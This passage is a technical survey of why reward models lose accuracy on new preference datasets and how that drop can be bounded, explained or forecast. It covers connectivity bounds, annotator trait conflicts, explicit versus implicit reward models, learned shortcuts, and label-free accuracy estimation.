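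### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues' measure, connectivity, applies to any class of reward models. Write Δf for the difference between the scores that model f gives to the two responses in a pair. Then

λ_conn = the minimum, over all f and g in H, of (source average of (Δf − Δg)²) / (target average of (Δf − Δg)²)

A connectivity of 0.01 means that some pair of models disagrees 100 times as much on the target as on the source, measured by squared score differences. It is hard to tell from the source labels which of the two is right, although the choice matters a lot on the target. For linear rewards, the connectivity λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_T^(−1/2) Σ_S Σ_T^(−1/2). It is 0.01 for transfer from Narrow to Broad and 1 for transfer from Broad to Narrow.

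Connectivity uses a ratio, whereas the HΔH-divergence uses a difference. Like the divergence, connectivity gets worse as the class grows, and it falls to 0 if the class contains models that differ only on the target. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using linear rewards as a proxy for larger classes that contain them. Poor connectivity for the linear class implies poor connectivity for the larger class, but good connectivity for the linear class doesn't guarantee good connectivity for the larger one.

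Their estimation-error theorem assumes that the class contains the true scores and that the source labels follow those scores. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average squared error in target score differences ≤ (constant / (λ_conn · c)) × (R + M · √(log(2/δ) / n))

R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, and c and M depend on the largest score the class allows. Halving the connectivity doubles the bound on the error.

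To turn this into a bound on accuracy, Pukdee and colleagues use the fact that a model orders a pair correctly if its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, or margin. For any k above 0,

target accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs with a true margin of at least k) − (bound on the squared error) / k²

Suppose the squared error is at most 0.1, 80% of target pairs have margins of at least 1, and 90% have margins of at least 0.5. Then k = 1 guarantees an accuracy of 80% − 10% = 70%, while k = 0.5 guarantees only 90% − 40% = 50%. Developers can use whichever k gives the highest guarantee. The guarantee depends on both margins and connectivity, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

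Like the divergences, connectivity doesn't involve labels, so it can't detect labelling shift.

### Tests on synthetic data

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on 16 artificial items, with a small neural network providing the true scores. They varied how they chose the losing response in each pair, from almost always a very bad one to almost always a very good one. Connectivity was about 4 for a nearly even choice and fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes. (Their definition for this experiment gives values twice as large as the formula above.)

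Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues point out that connectivity describes the worst case, so the pair of models that are indistinguishable on the source data may not include the true one. When they chose the losing responses to maximise connectivity, accuracy improved only if the true margins were already large.

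Connectivity is a single minimum, so it also doesn't show how many directions are badly covered. A linear reward with 4,096 features can have a connectivity of 0.0009 whether one direction is that badly covered or all of them are. If only one is, and the source matches the target in all the others, Ge and colleagues' trace rises from 4,096 to about 5,200, so their bound on the extra loss grows by 27%. If every direction is that badly covered, the trace is about 4.6 million.

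Connectivity is also hard to calculate for neural networks. Pukdee and colleagues trained two networks to minimize the ratio, which gives only an upper limit on the true minimum. When they repeated this in the most extreme case, where the losing responses were very bad, the estimates had a standard deviation almost as large as their mean.

### The test on real preference datasets

In their experiment on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the models on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows averages over five runs, with standard errors for connectivity and accuracy.

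| Source | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 ± 0.05 | 74.0% ± 0.3 | 8.2 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 74.8% ± 0.5 | 7.4 points |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 ± 0.29 | 78.4% ± 0.2 | 3.8 points |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 ± 0.16 | 82.2% ± 0.1 | 0 points |

The rank correlation with accuracy is 0.6 for connectivity and 0.2 for margin, but four sources are too few to show much. A random ranking would reach a correlation of 0.6 or higher 21% of the time (5 of the 24 possible orders). The accuracies of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are also too close to rank with confidence, and reversing their order would raise the correlation for connectivity to 0.8.

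Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a source needs both good connectivity and large margins, and they attribute UltraFeedback's lead over SHP to its larger margin. But the margins in the table are calculated from the trained models' scores, while the theorem uses the true scores of the target pairs. Doubling a model's weights would double its margin without changing its accuracy. All four models were tested on the same pairs, so the theorem's margin term is the same for all of them and can't explain why one did better than another. If connectivity alone determined the ranking, SHP would come first, but it came 3.8 points behind UltraFeedback, a difference of more than ten standard errors.

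UltraFeedback's connectivity to itself should be 1 by definition, but the measured value is about 0.0009, lower than SHP's 0.0015. Relabelling can't explain this, because connectivity doesn't depend on labels. Sampling error may be part of the reason, since the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with thousands of rows is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs. The calculation may also have left out the target matrix. Pukdee and colleagues prove the formula with both the source and target matrices, but also describe linear connectivity more loosely as the smallest eigenvalue of "the covariance matrix". If they used only the source matrix, the numbers would measure how varied each source's comparisons are, and would be the same for any target.

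Every transfer in this experiment ends at UltraFeedback, so the experiment doesn't test whether connectivity can predict which direction of transfer between two datasets works better. Calculating connectivity in both directions for the datasets Le and colleagues used would require only the text of the pairs and a frozen language model.

### Is the bound numerically informative?

At the connectivities in the table, the bound is vacuous by a huge factor. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but the proof does. Removing some slack from its steps gives

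average squared error ≤ (2 / (λ_conn · c)) × (4R + 6M · √(log(2/δ) / n))

If score differences can't exceed m, then c = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) and M = log(1 + e^m). We can make every remaining choice in the bound's favour by setting R to zero, giving every target pair the largest possible margin and choosing m = 1.75, which makes the guarantee strongest. With 10,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the accuracy bound is then 1 − 1.14 / λ_conn, which is negative even for a perfectly matched source (λ_conn = 1). The next table shows how many training pairs the bound would need to guarantee 50% accuracy, the same as random guessing.

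| Source | Connectivity | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.000085 | 7.2 trillion |
| HH-RLHF | 0.00033 | 480 billion |
| UltraFeedback | 0.0009 | 65 billion |
| SHP | 0.0015 | 23 billion |
| Perfect match | 1 | 52,000 |

The real models were 74% to 82% accurate after training on 10,000 pairs.

The bound is even worse with more realistic margins, which average about 9 to 11 points in the trained models. If true margins were 11 points, c would be about 0.000017, and the amount subtracted in the accuracy bound would be about 1,100 times as large as with m = 1.75. The drop in c outweighs the benefit that larger margins are supposed to have for transfer.

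Zhu and colleagues' guarantee has a similar problem. If scores can range from −5 to 5, 1/γ is about 150. With 4,096 features and 10,000 pairs, the guarantee then limits the typical error in source score differences only to about 96C, where C is an unspecified constant, even though no score difference can exceed 10.

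## How much do differing preferences and learned shortcuts contribute to the drop?

Differing preferences and learned shortcuts can each change a reward model's accuracy by tens of points. Reversing 1,000 labels in one training set raised accuracy on safety questions by 37 points. In another experiment, researchers trained two kinds of reward model on the same maths pairs and tested both on the same new maths test. One kind lost 46 points of accuracy and the other gained 2. No distance calculated from the datasets' text could have predicted either result.

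### Which traits annotators reward

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find which features of responses predict the labels in a preference dataset. They turn each response in a pair into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few features, reduces each difference to about four active features out of 32. A language model then describes the features in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes a response's chance of being preferred over another of equal length.

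They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. One dataset, Community Alignment, contains four deliberately different answers to each prompt, all from the same language model. The table shows some of the largest effects and conflicts.

| Dataset | Trait of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
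| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

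Chatbot Arena's voters and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators prefer opposite responses to harmful requests. In the Arena pairs that show the refusal trait most strongly, one model rightly declines a toxic request, but voters overwhelmingly choose the other model's response. Jokes make a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Other preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, are consistent across the datasets.

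Movva and colleagues also tested how the conflict over refusals affects a reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Chatbot Arena votes and evaluated it on the safety questions from RewardBench 2. It picked the right response only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the labels of the 1,000 training pairs that showed the refusal trait most strongly, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in the other areas. Reversing the labels did not change the text of the training pairs, so any text-based distance to RewardBench 2 stayed the same.

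However, a trait can have different effects in two datasets even if the annotators follow the same rule. For example, annotators in Community Alignment tend to penalise responses that bring up sustainability. About three-quarters of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation. The penalised responses mention sustainability when someone wants help building a website or choosing an outfit for a formal event. The same annotators might reward the topic in answers to questions about the climate. An apparent labelling shift could therefore come from a change in the prompts.

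The lists of traits are also incomplete. For Chatbot Arena, the listed traits achieve 93% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, but for HH-RLHF they achieve only 30%, so that list is missing most of what decides preferences.

### Different annotators, same pairs

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, compared different kinds of annotator on the same text. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of 10,000 pairs. An AI judge marked which response showed more of a trait, such as verbosity. If one response shows more of the trait in a share r of the pairs, and the annotator chooses that response in a share a of those, then

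strength = r × (2a − 1)

A strength of 0 means that the trait doesn't help to predict the annotator's choices, and 1 means that it predicts them perfectly.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena voters | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo on MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
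| More concise | −0.09 | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

A rule that always picks the response with more of the trait, and guesses when the two responses have the same amount, agrees with the annotator on (1 + strength) / 2 of the pairs. Picking the more verbose response would match the first set of expert labels on 65% of MultiPref's pairs and GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 69%. It would match only 58% on Chatbot Arena, but the responses there also differ from MultiPref's. Findeis and colleagues report a similar preference for verbose and confident answers in PRISM, but a stronger preference for politeness.

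Replacing human annotators with GPT-4 Turbo therefore changes the rewarded traits only a little. This is some evidence, though not strong evidence, that the switch from human judges to GPT-4 doesn't explain the poor transfer between HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. Annotators with similar tastes overall can still disagree about individual pairs. Agreement rates of 65% and 69% with the verbosity rule are possible whether the two sets of labels conflict on as few as 4% of pairs or as many as 66%.

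### How a conflict enters λ

In the two-rule example, a change in the target annotators' preferences raised λ, the lowest sum of source and target errors that one model can achieve. A disagreement between source and target annotators over a single trait raises λ in the same way, but only to the extent that both datasets contain pairs affected by the disagreement.

Suppose that some pairs in both datasets consist of a refusal and a response that complies with a harmful request. In the source, 80% of annotators prefer compliance, while 80% of those in the target prefer the refusal. A model that scores such pairs the same way in both datasets can match the majority preference in only one of them. The table compares this case with one in which 80% of each group prefers compliance.

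| Share of such pairs in source | Share in target | Increase in λ | Increase in the source-trained model's target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6 points | 6 points |
| 10% | 30% | 6 points | 18 points |
| 30% | 10% | 6 points | 6 points |

The increase in λ depends on how common these pairs are in the dataset where they are rarer, because the best joint model matches the annotators who see more of them. A source-trained model always matches the source annotators, so its extra error depends on how common the pairs are in the target. The bound still holds in the second row. Two models that differ only on refusals disagree on 10% of source pairs and 30% of target pairs, so ½d is at least 0.2.

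A difference in the strength of a preference doesn't by itself create this kind of conflict. If 65% of one group and 69% of another prefer the longer of two responses, the same choice is best for both. But when traits compete, for example when the longer response is also less accurate, a group with a slightly stronger preference for length may prefer a different response from the other group.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

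Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop into parts due to input shift and labelling shift. They compare the two labelling rules only on inputs that are common in both datasets. For this they define a shared distribution, which gives each example z a probability proportional to

p_S(z) · p_T(z) / (p_S(z) + p_T(z))

An example that is rare in either dataset is also rare in the shared distribution. The drop splits into three steps: moving from source to shared inputs, switching from source to target labels, and moving from shared to target inputs.

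In the importance-weighting example, the model was 80% accurate on short responses and 60% accurate on long ones, and short responses made up 80% of the source and 20% of the target. Suppose the target annotators also follow a different rule, which the model matches on 75% of short responses and 50% of long ones.

| Pairs | Labels | Accuracy | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (80% short) | Source | 76% | – |
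| Shared (50% short) | Source | 70% | 6 points |
| Shared (50% short) | Target | 62.5% | 7.5 points |
| Target (20% short) | Target | 55% | 7.5 points |

Labelling shift accounts for 7.5 points of the 21-point drop, and input shift for the other 13.5. Importance weighting would forecast 64%, missing the last 9 points of the drop. Labelling shift's share is smaller than 9 points because the shared distribution contains fewer long responses, where the two rules differ most. A different shared distribution would give slightly different numbers, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend much on this choice.

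A developer can estimate the steps by training a classifier to tell source pairs from target pairs. With equal numbers of each, the developer weights every source pair by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and every target pair by its estimated probability of coming from the source. These weights lie between 0 and 1, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit. The method needs labels for some target pairs, but only enough to test a model, not to train one. A developer can therefore use it to explain a measured drop but not to forecast one.

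The datasets must also overlap. If the classifier never makes a mistake, there are no shared pairs on which to compare the labelling rules. If it misclassifies 1% of the pairs from each dataset and gives equal weight to all pairs it assigns to the same dataset, HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs would carry about as much information as 36 unweighted pairs. About nine of the 915 would have half of the total weight. The accuracy on shared pairs would have a standard error of about 7 points, nearly as large as the labelling effect in the example. Those nine pairs would also be unusual for HelpSteer3, so the annotators' disagreement about them might not be typical.

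Using a small set of features, such as length and topic, would give more overlap but make the labelling part harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues trained a model on West Virginia census records to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the split attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment. The cause was that the records left out education, which differs between the two states. A model that included education reached 70% in Maryland. Similarly, if a split for reward models used only length and topic, a difference in how often the longer response is correct would look like a difference in the annotators' taste.

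Cai and colleagues also examined a method that trains an image classifier to give source and target similar features, much as DIAL does for reward models. On satellite images, the method reduced the loss due to different features but increased the loss due to different labels for the same features. Accuracy on the target was no better than with ordinary training. Zhao and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure.

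Neither of these applications involves reward models, and Le and colleagues don't split their drops in this way. PKU-SafeRLHF would be an ideal test case because it has two sets of labels, and the whole drop from one set to the other should count as labelling shift.

### Two kinds of reward model

The drop also depends on how a model learns from the source. So far, the reward models have been explicit, with an added part that turns a language model's features into a score. DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, also produces an implicit reward model. Its score is

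r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the trained language model, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. A response gets a high score if training has made it more likely.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models and preference data. They trained each model on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena and tested it on five other datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, so neither kind had a clear advantage. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and 7 points at most.

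Lin and colleagues ran two further tests that each changed only part of the input. To change the prompts, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 models write new answers, which GPT-4 judged by UltraFeedback's procedure. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests. Labelling shift probably doesn't explain its advantage, because the judges and procedures stayed the same.

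Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found much larger differences. The table shows average accuracy for reward models built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a set of preference pairs about mathematics.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit drop | Implicit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
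| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | – | – |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% | 13.1 | −7.4 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% | – | – |
| RewardMATH | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% | −1.7 | 45.7 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% | 46.6 | 45.5 |

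In the fifth row, the two kinds of reward model have the same source, target, language models and home accuracy, but their drops differ by 47 points. In the second row, the implicit model has the smaller drop only because its home accuracy was lower.

### Why the implicit model fails on new wording

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by how one training step changes the score of a new response. They assume that the language model's features stay fixed. For an explicit model, let h be the features of the new response, h⁺ those of the preferred training response and h⁻ those of the rejected one. Then

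change in score ∝ h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The new response gains if its features are more like those of the preferred response. Wording matters only through the features, which often capture meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer gains too.

For an implicit model, the change in a new response's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. When the training token comes from the preferred response and the two tokens' contexts have similar features, the pair raises the score if the tokens are the same but can lower it if they differ. A paraphrase of a preferred response can therefore get a lower score after training.

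In a simple case with fixed features and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model orders exactly 50% of pairs correctly when neither token appeared as a response in training. An explicit reward model can order such pairs correctly if the features separate good responses from bad ones.

They also tested the explanation directly by training reward models to prefer a few fixed expressions of agreement with a statement to a few expressions of disagreement. Explicit and implicit models were both perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far below chance.

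A rival explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder than recognising. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the correct response is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models never produced a correct route, but they recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than explicit models, so they don't need to write correct responses to recognise them.

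Reliance on wording doesn't explain all the results. After training on UltraFeedback, implicit models were almost 10 points more accurate than explicit ones on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why. Lin and colleagues' results looked more uniform, perhaps because they tested mainly on chat and summaries.

### Models that ignore the image

When a reward model scores answers about images, researchers can look for shortcuts directly by removing the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. Accuracy averaged 91.4% on held-out pairs from the training dataset but 68.1% on the other datasets. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on held-out POVID pairs but 47.8% on one of the other datasets.

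Removing the images from both training and testing lowered home accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The text alone predicted the labels almost as well as the text and images together, although the task was to judge whether an answer fits an image. POVID's makers created bad answers by inserting false details into good ones, so a model can learn without using the image that answers with irrelevant descriptions are bad.

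Length is another possible shortcut. The preferred answer is longer in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Ignoring ties, a model that always picked the shorter answer would score 68.5% on POVID and 32.2% on RLHF-V. But length isn't the main shortcut, because text-only models stayed accurate on test sets from the dataset they were trained on when the preferred answer was longer in exactly half the pairs.

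To measure how much the full models depend on text, Li and colleagues split each new dataset into the pairs a text-only model got right and the pairs it got wrong. The full models were 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right. This gap probably overstates the dependence, because a wrong label makes both models look wrong at once. If 10% of labels were wrong and two unrelated models each picked the truly better answer 90% of the time, the gap would still be 39 points.

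Their remedy provides better evidence. During training, it uses a text-only model to identify the pairs that text alone doesn't explain, and gives those pairs more weight in the full model's training. This raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. Unlike importance weighting, the remedy uses no target data, so ordinary training had left useful information in the source data unused, as in Driss and colleagues' experiment.

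### What reward models memorise

Reward models for text have shortcuts too, but nobody can remove them as easily as an image. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by changing the training set. They trained 25 copies of a small Llama reward model on different subsets of the users in PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of the other five. For each pair, they calculated

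memorisation = average probability of the correct choice when the pair is in training − the same average when it isn't

Information about users and models, together with 84 features of each response, explained 39% of the variation in memorisation for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment.

In PRISM, the most important predictor was which of 21 language models had written the responses. The reward models seemed to recognise the style of models that users generally liked, and had to memorise the pairs in which a less popular model won. A preference for one model's style helps little on a dataset such as Community Alignment, where the same model wrote every response.

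In Community Alignment, the pairs that reward models had to memorise often came from annotators with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. The reward models may therefore have learned an artefact of how the data was collected.

On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple cues such as length and compliance with the request. They memorised exceptions to these cues, such as pairs in which users preferred a short answer or a refusal. The models could therefore transfer less well to a dataset where those exceptions are common.

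The reward models also memorised pairs in which the user strongly preferred one response, although ideally they would learn these from general rules. In PRISM, this happened partly because the training objective included the strength of each user's preference. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no information about preference strength.

These results identify likely shortcuts but don't show how much they reduce accuracy on another dataset. The held-out pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and each memorisation score relies on only five models that weren't trained on that pair. The links between features and memorisation are also correlations.

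### What two datasets can determine

A forecast based only on the source and target datasets gives the same drop for every model trained on the source. For RewardMATH and RewardBench's maths pairs, the best single forecast for the explicit and implicit models is a drop of 22 points, which is wrong by almost 24 points for both. From UltraFeedback to maths and code, the best single forecast is wrong by about 10 points.

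A single number predicts the drop much better for models that learn in the same way, such as Le and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models, whose drops nearly matched. Information about the two datasets may therefore be enough to predict the drop for one training method, but that prediction may fail for another.

Unlabelled text can show how easy the datasets are to tell apart and whether the source contains the kinds of comparison that matter in the target. Labels from both datasets can also show conflicts, such as the one over refusals. But even complete knowledge of both datasets wouldn't show which rule a model will learn. For example, a rule based on text alone and a rule that also uses the image can both fit POVID almost perfectly, and neither the HΔH-divergence nor λ identifies which one the model will learn.

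D(h), the version of the divergence for one trained model, can differ between explicit and implicit reward models, but it still doesn't depend on the target labels.

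## What else can forecast accuracy on a new preference dataset?

The most dependable way to forecast a reward model's accuracy on the target is to label a few hundred target pairs. Other methods estimate accuracy from a trained model's own predictions, without target labels. On images and short texts, they often came within a few points of the true accuracy. But they can't detect a change in the rule that decides preferences, and the studies that introduced them didn't test them on preference pairs. Tests of these methods on unlabelled preference data seem to be rare, if any exist, even in the 2025 and 2026 literature.

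### Accuracy on a line

If researchers train many models on one dataset and plot each model's accuracy there against its accuracy on another dataset, the points often lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern for a wide range of image datasets. The line is

Φ⁻¹(A(S→T)) = a · Φ⁻¹(A(S→S)) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216 for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and tested on a later imitation of it. A model with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 should then reach about 81% on the imitation, and a model with 95% should reach about 88%.

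Miller and colleagues list ten pairs of datasets on which models' source and target accuracies follow a line. On nine of them, the line explained at least 94% of the variation in target accuracy. Changing a model's design, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line, not away from it. Domain-adaptation bounds don't capture this pattern, because they predict target accuracy precisely only when it must be close to source accuracy. Here, source accuracy predicts target accuracy even though the two differ a lot.

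Fitting the line requires the accuracy of several models on the target dataset, so a developer needs labelled target data and could use it to test the new model directly instead of predicting its accuracy.

Forecasting from a line that uses only home accuracy also fails on some datasets. When Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from another hospital, models with 95% home accuracy scored anywhere from 50% to 95%. The same can happen with reward models. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on RewardMATH. Both types had home accuracies of about 97%, so the line would give them about the same forecast, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit models scored 51.5%.

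With more training data, a reward model's accuracy on its home dataset and on a new one may not rise together either. Shen and colleagues found that more data raised home accuracy but often failed to raise accuracy on RewardBench. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) may explain why. More data can reduce source error while increasing target error when labels are noisy and the inputs contain irrelevant features, and preference data have both problems.

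### Agreement between models

Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without target labels. The share of examples on which two neural networks make the same prediction often follows nearly the same line as accuracy, and anyone can measure agreement on unlabelled text. The simplest version of their method has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on held-out source examples and on target examples.
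2. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale.
3. Use its slope and intercept to convert each model's source accuracy into a forecast for the target.

A refined version also uses how often a particular model agrees with the others on the target, and it needs at least three models. Its average error was between 0.3 and 2.1 points on seven of the eight image datasets where the linear relationship held, and 3.9 points on the eighth. On two datasets where the relationship didn't hold, the error was about 5 points. A developer can detect this problem in advance, because the agreement rates don't follow a line on those datasets either.

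The models can be copies saved at different stages of a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to pretrained models. Language models with different pretraining, fine-tuned to answer questions, all followed the same line. This is encouraging for reward models, which developers also fine-tune from various language models.

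However, agreement doesn't depend on labels, so like a distance calculated from text, it can't detect labelling shift. Random errors in target labels don't change any model's predictions, so if the models agreed equally often on the Clean and Noisy datasets in the earlier example, agreement would also miss the 16-point drop.

Disagreement between two models gives one warning that needs no assumptions. If they disagree about a pair, at least one is wrong, so their target error rates add up to at least their disagreement rate on the target. With the average accuracies from RewardMATH, an explicit and an implicit model would agree on at least 94% of source pairs but only 50% to 53% of target pairs. Without any target labels, a developer would know that at least one model had a target error above 23%, but not which one.

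### Confidence thresholds

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast accuracy using only one model. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples below it equals the model's source error. The predicted target accuracy is the share of target examples above the same threshold.

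For a reward model, confidence depends on the lead, the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose a model is 75% accurate on source pairs, and 25% of those pairs have leads below 0.4. If 35% of target pairs have leads below 0.4, the forecast accuracy is 65%, the share of the remaining target pairs. The rule can give absurd results after a large shift. If every target lead were below 0.4, it would forecast 0% accuracy, although random guessing would get 50%.

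The average error was 1.6 points for Amazon reviews and 7.1 points for online comments. For images, it was much larger when the target contained new kinds of object within familiar categories, ranging from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets. The other methods compared did even worse on those four datasets. Moving between preference datasets may be more like this image case, since it often brings new kinds of prompt and response.

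Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. When the two conflict, they partly cancel and the lead shrinks, so the threshold can detect that the shortcut has stopped working. In this model, the forecast is exact no matter how often the shortcut is wrong, as long as the reliable feature keeps the same distribution. If differences in the reliable feature become smaller, the forecast can be too high. This could easily happen as language models improve and the two responses in a pair become closer in quality.

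The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. It would count the US elections pair from Bai and colleagues' tests as correct, because their reward models strongly preferred the wrong answer.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of forecasting accuracy can work for every kind of shift, a counterpart to the impossibility theorems for training.

### A bound from a trained critic

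In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) started from the bound for a particular model, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D(h) + λ. They made it practical by estimating D(h) and replacing λ with an assumption.

They train a second model, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target. Write h′ for the critic. Its disagreement discrepancy is

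Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

If one rule y\* determines the labels in both datasets, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y\*) exactly. Nobody can calculate Δ(h, y\*) without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than the critic's discrepancy. The critic tries to make h look as bad as possible, while the true rule has no such aim. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) · log(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T))

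The first two terms on the right are measured on n_S held-out source examples and n_T target examples. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so only experiments can justify confidence in it.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested it on 11 image benchmarks with δ = 1%. Their critic was a linear layer on either the network's final features or its outputs. The table covers ordinary models and includes the confidence threshold for comparison.

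| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Cases in which true accuracy was at least as high as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic on outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% |
| Critic on outputs, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 75.6% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30.0% |

The confidence threshold's estimate is closer to the actual accuracy on average than the critic's bound, but it is usually too high. The critic's bound almost never exceeds the actual accuracy, but it gives a much lower figure. Some test sets had as few as 68 examples, which made the sampling term large.

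The bound is less reliable when training has made source and target features similar, because a critic then can't separate the datasets even if h makes many mistakes on the target. For such models, the version of the bound that uses outputs held in only 75% of cases. A reward model trained with DIAL could have the same problem.

Later studies tried to tighten or correct the bound. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) noticed that the critic gets conflicting training signals where source and target overlap, so they give less weight to disagreement on target examples that resemble the source. For the version that uses outputs, the bound's average distance from true accuracy fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound held in 93.4% of cases instead of 98.9%. The change would probably help little with preference datasets that a classifier can easily tell apart, because they have little overlap.

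Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the critic's training objective can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes. The original objective is sound for preference pairs, which have only two possible labels. But they found that the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows at small values of δ, even with their improved objective. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no excess failures for ordinary models. The newer test also included models trained to make source and target look alike, which may explain part of the difference.

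### Applying the critic to preference pairs

A developer could easily train a critic for a reward model by freezing the model's features and training a new linear scoring layer on source and target pairs. Each source pair would be labeled with the reward model's choice, and each target pair with the opposite choice. This search resembles the one for connectivity, except that only the critic is trained and the reward model is fixed, whereas the connectivity search varies both models.

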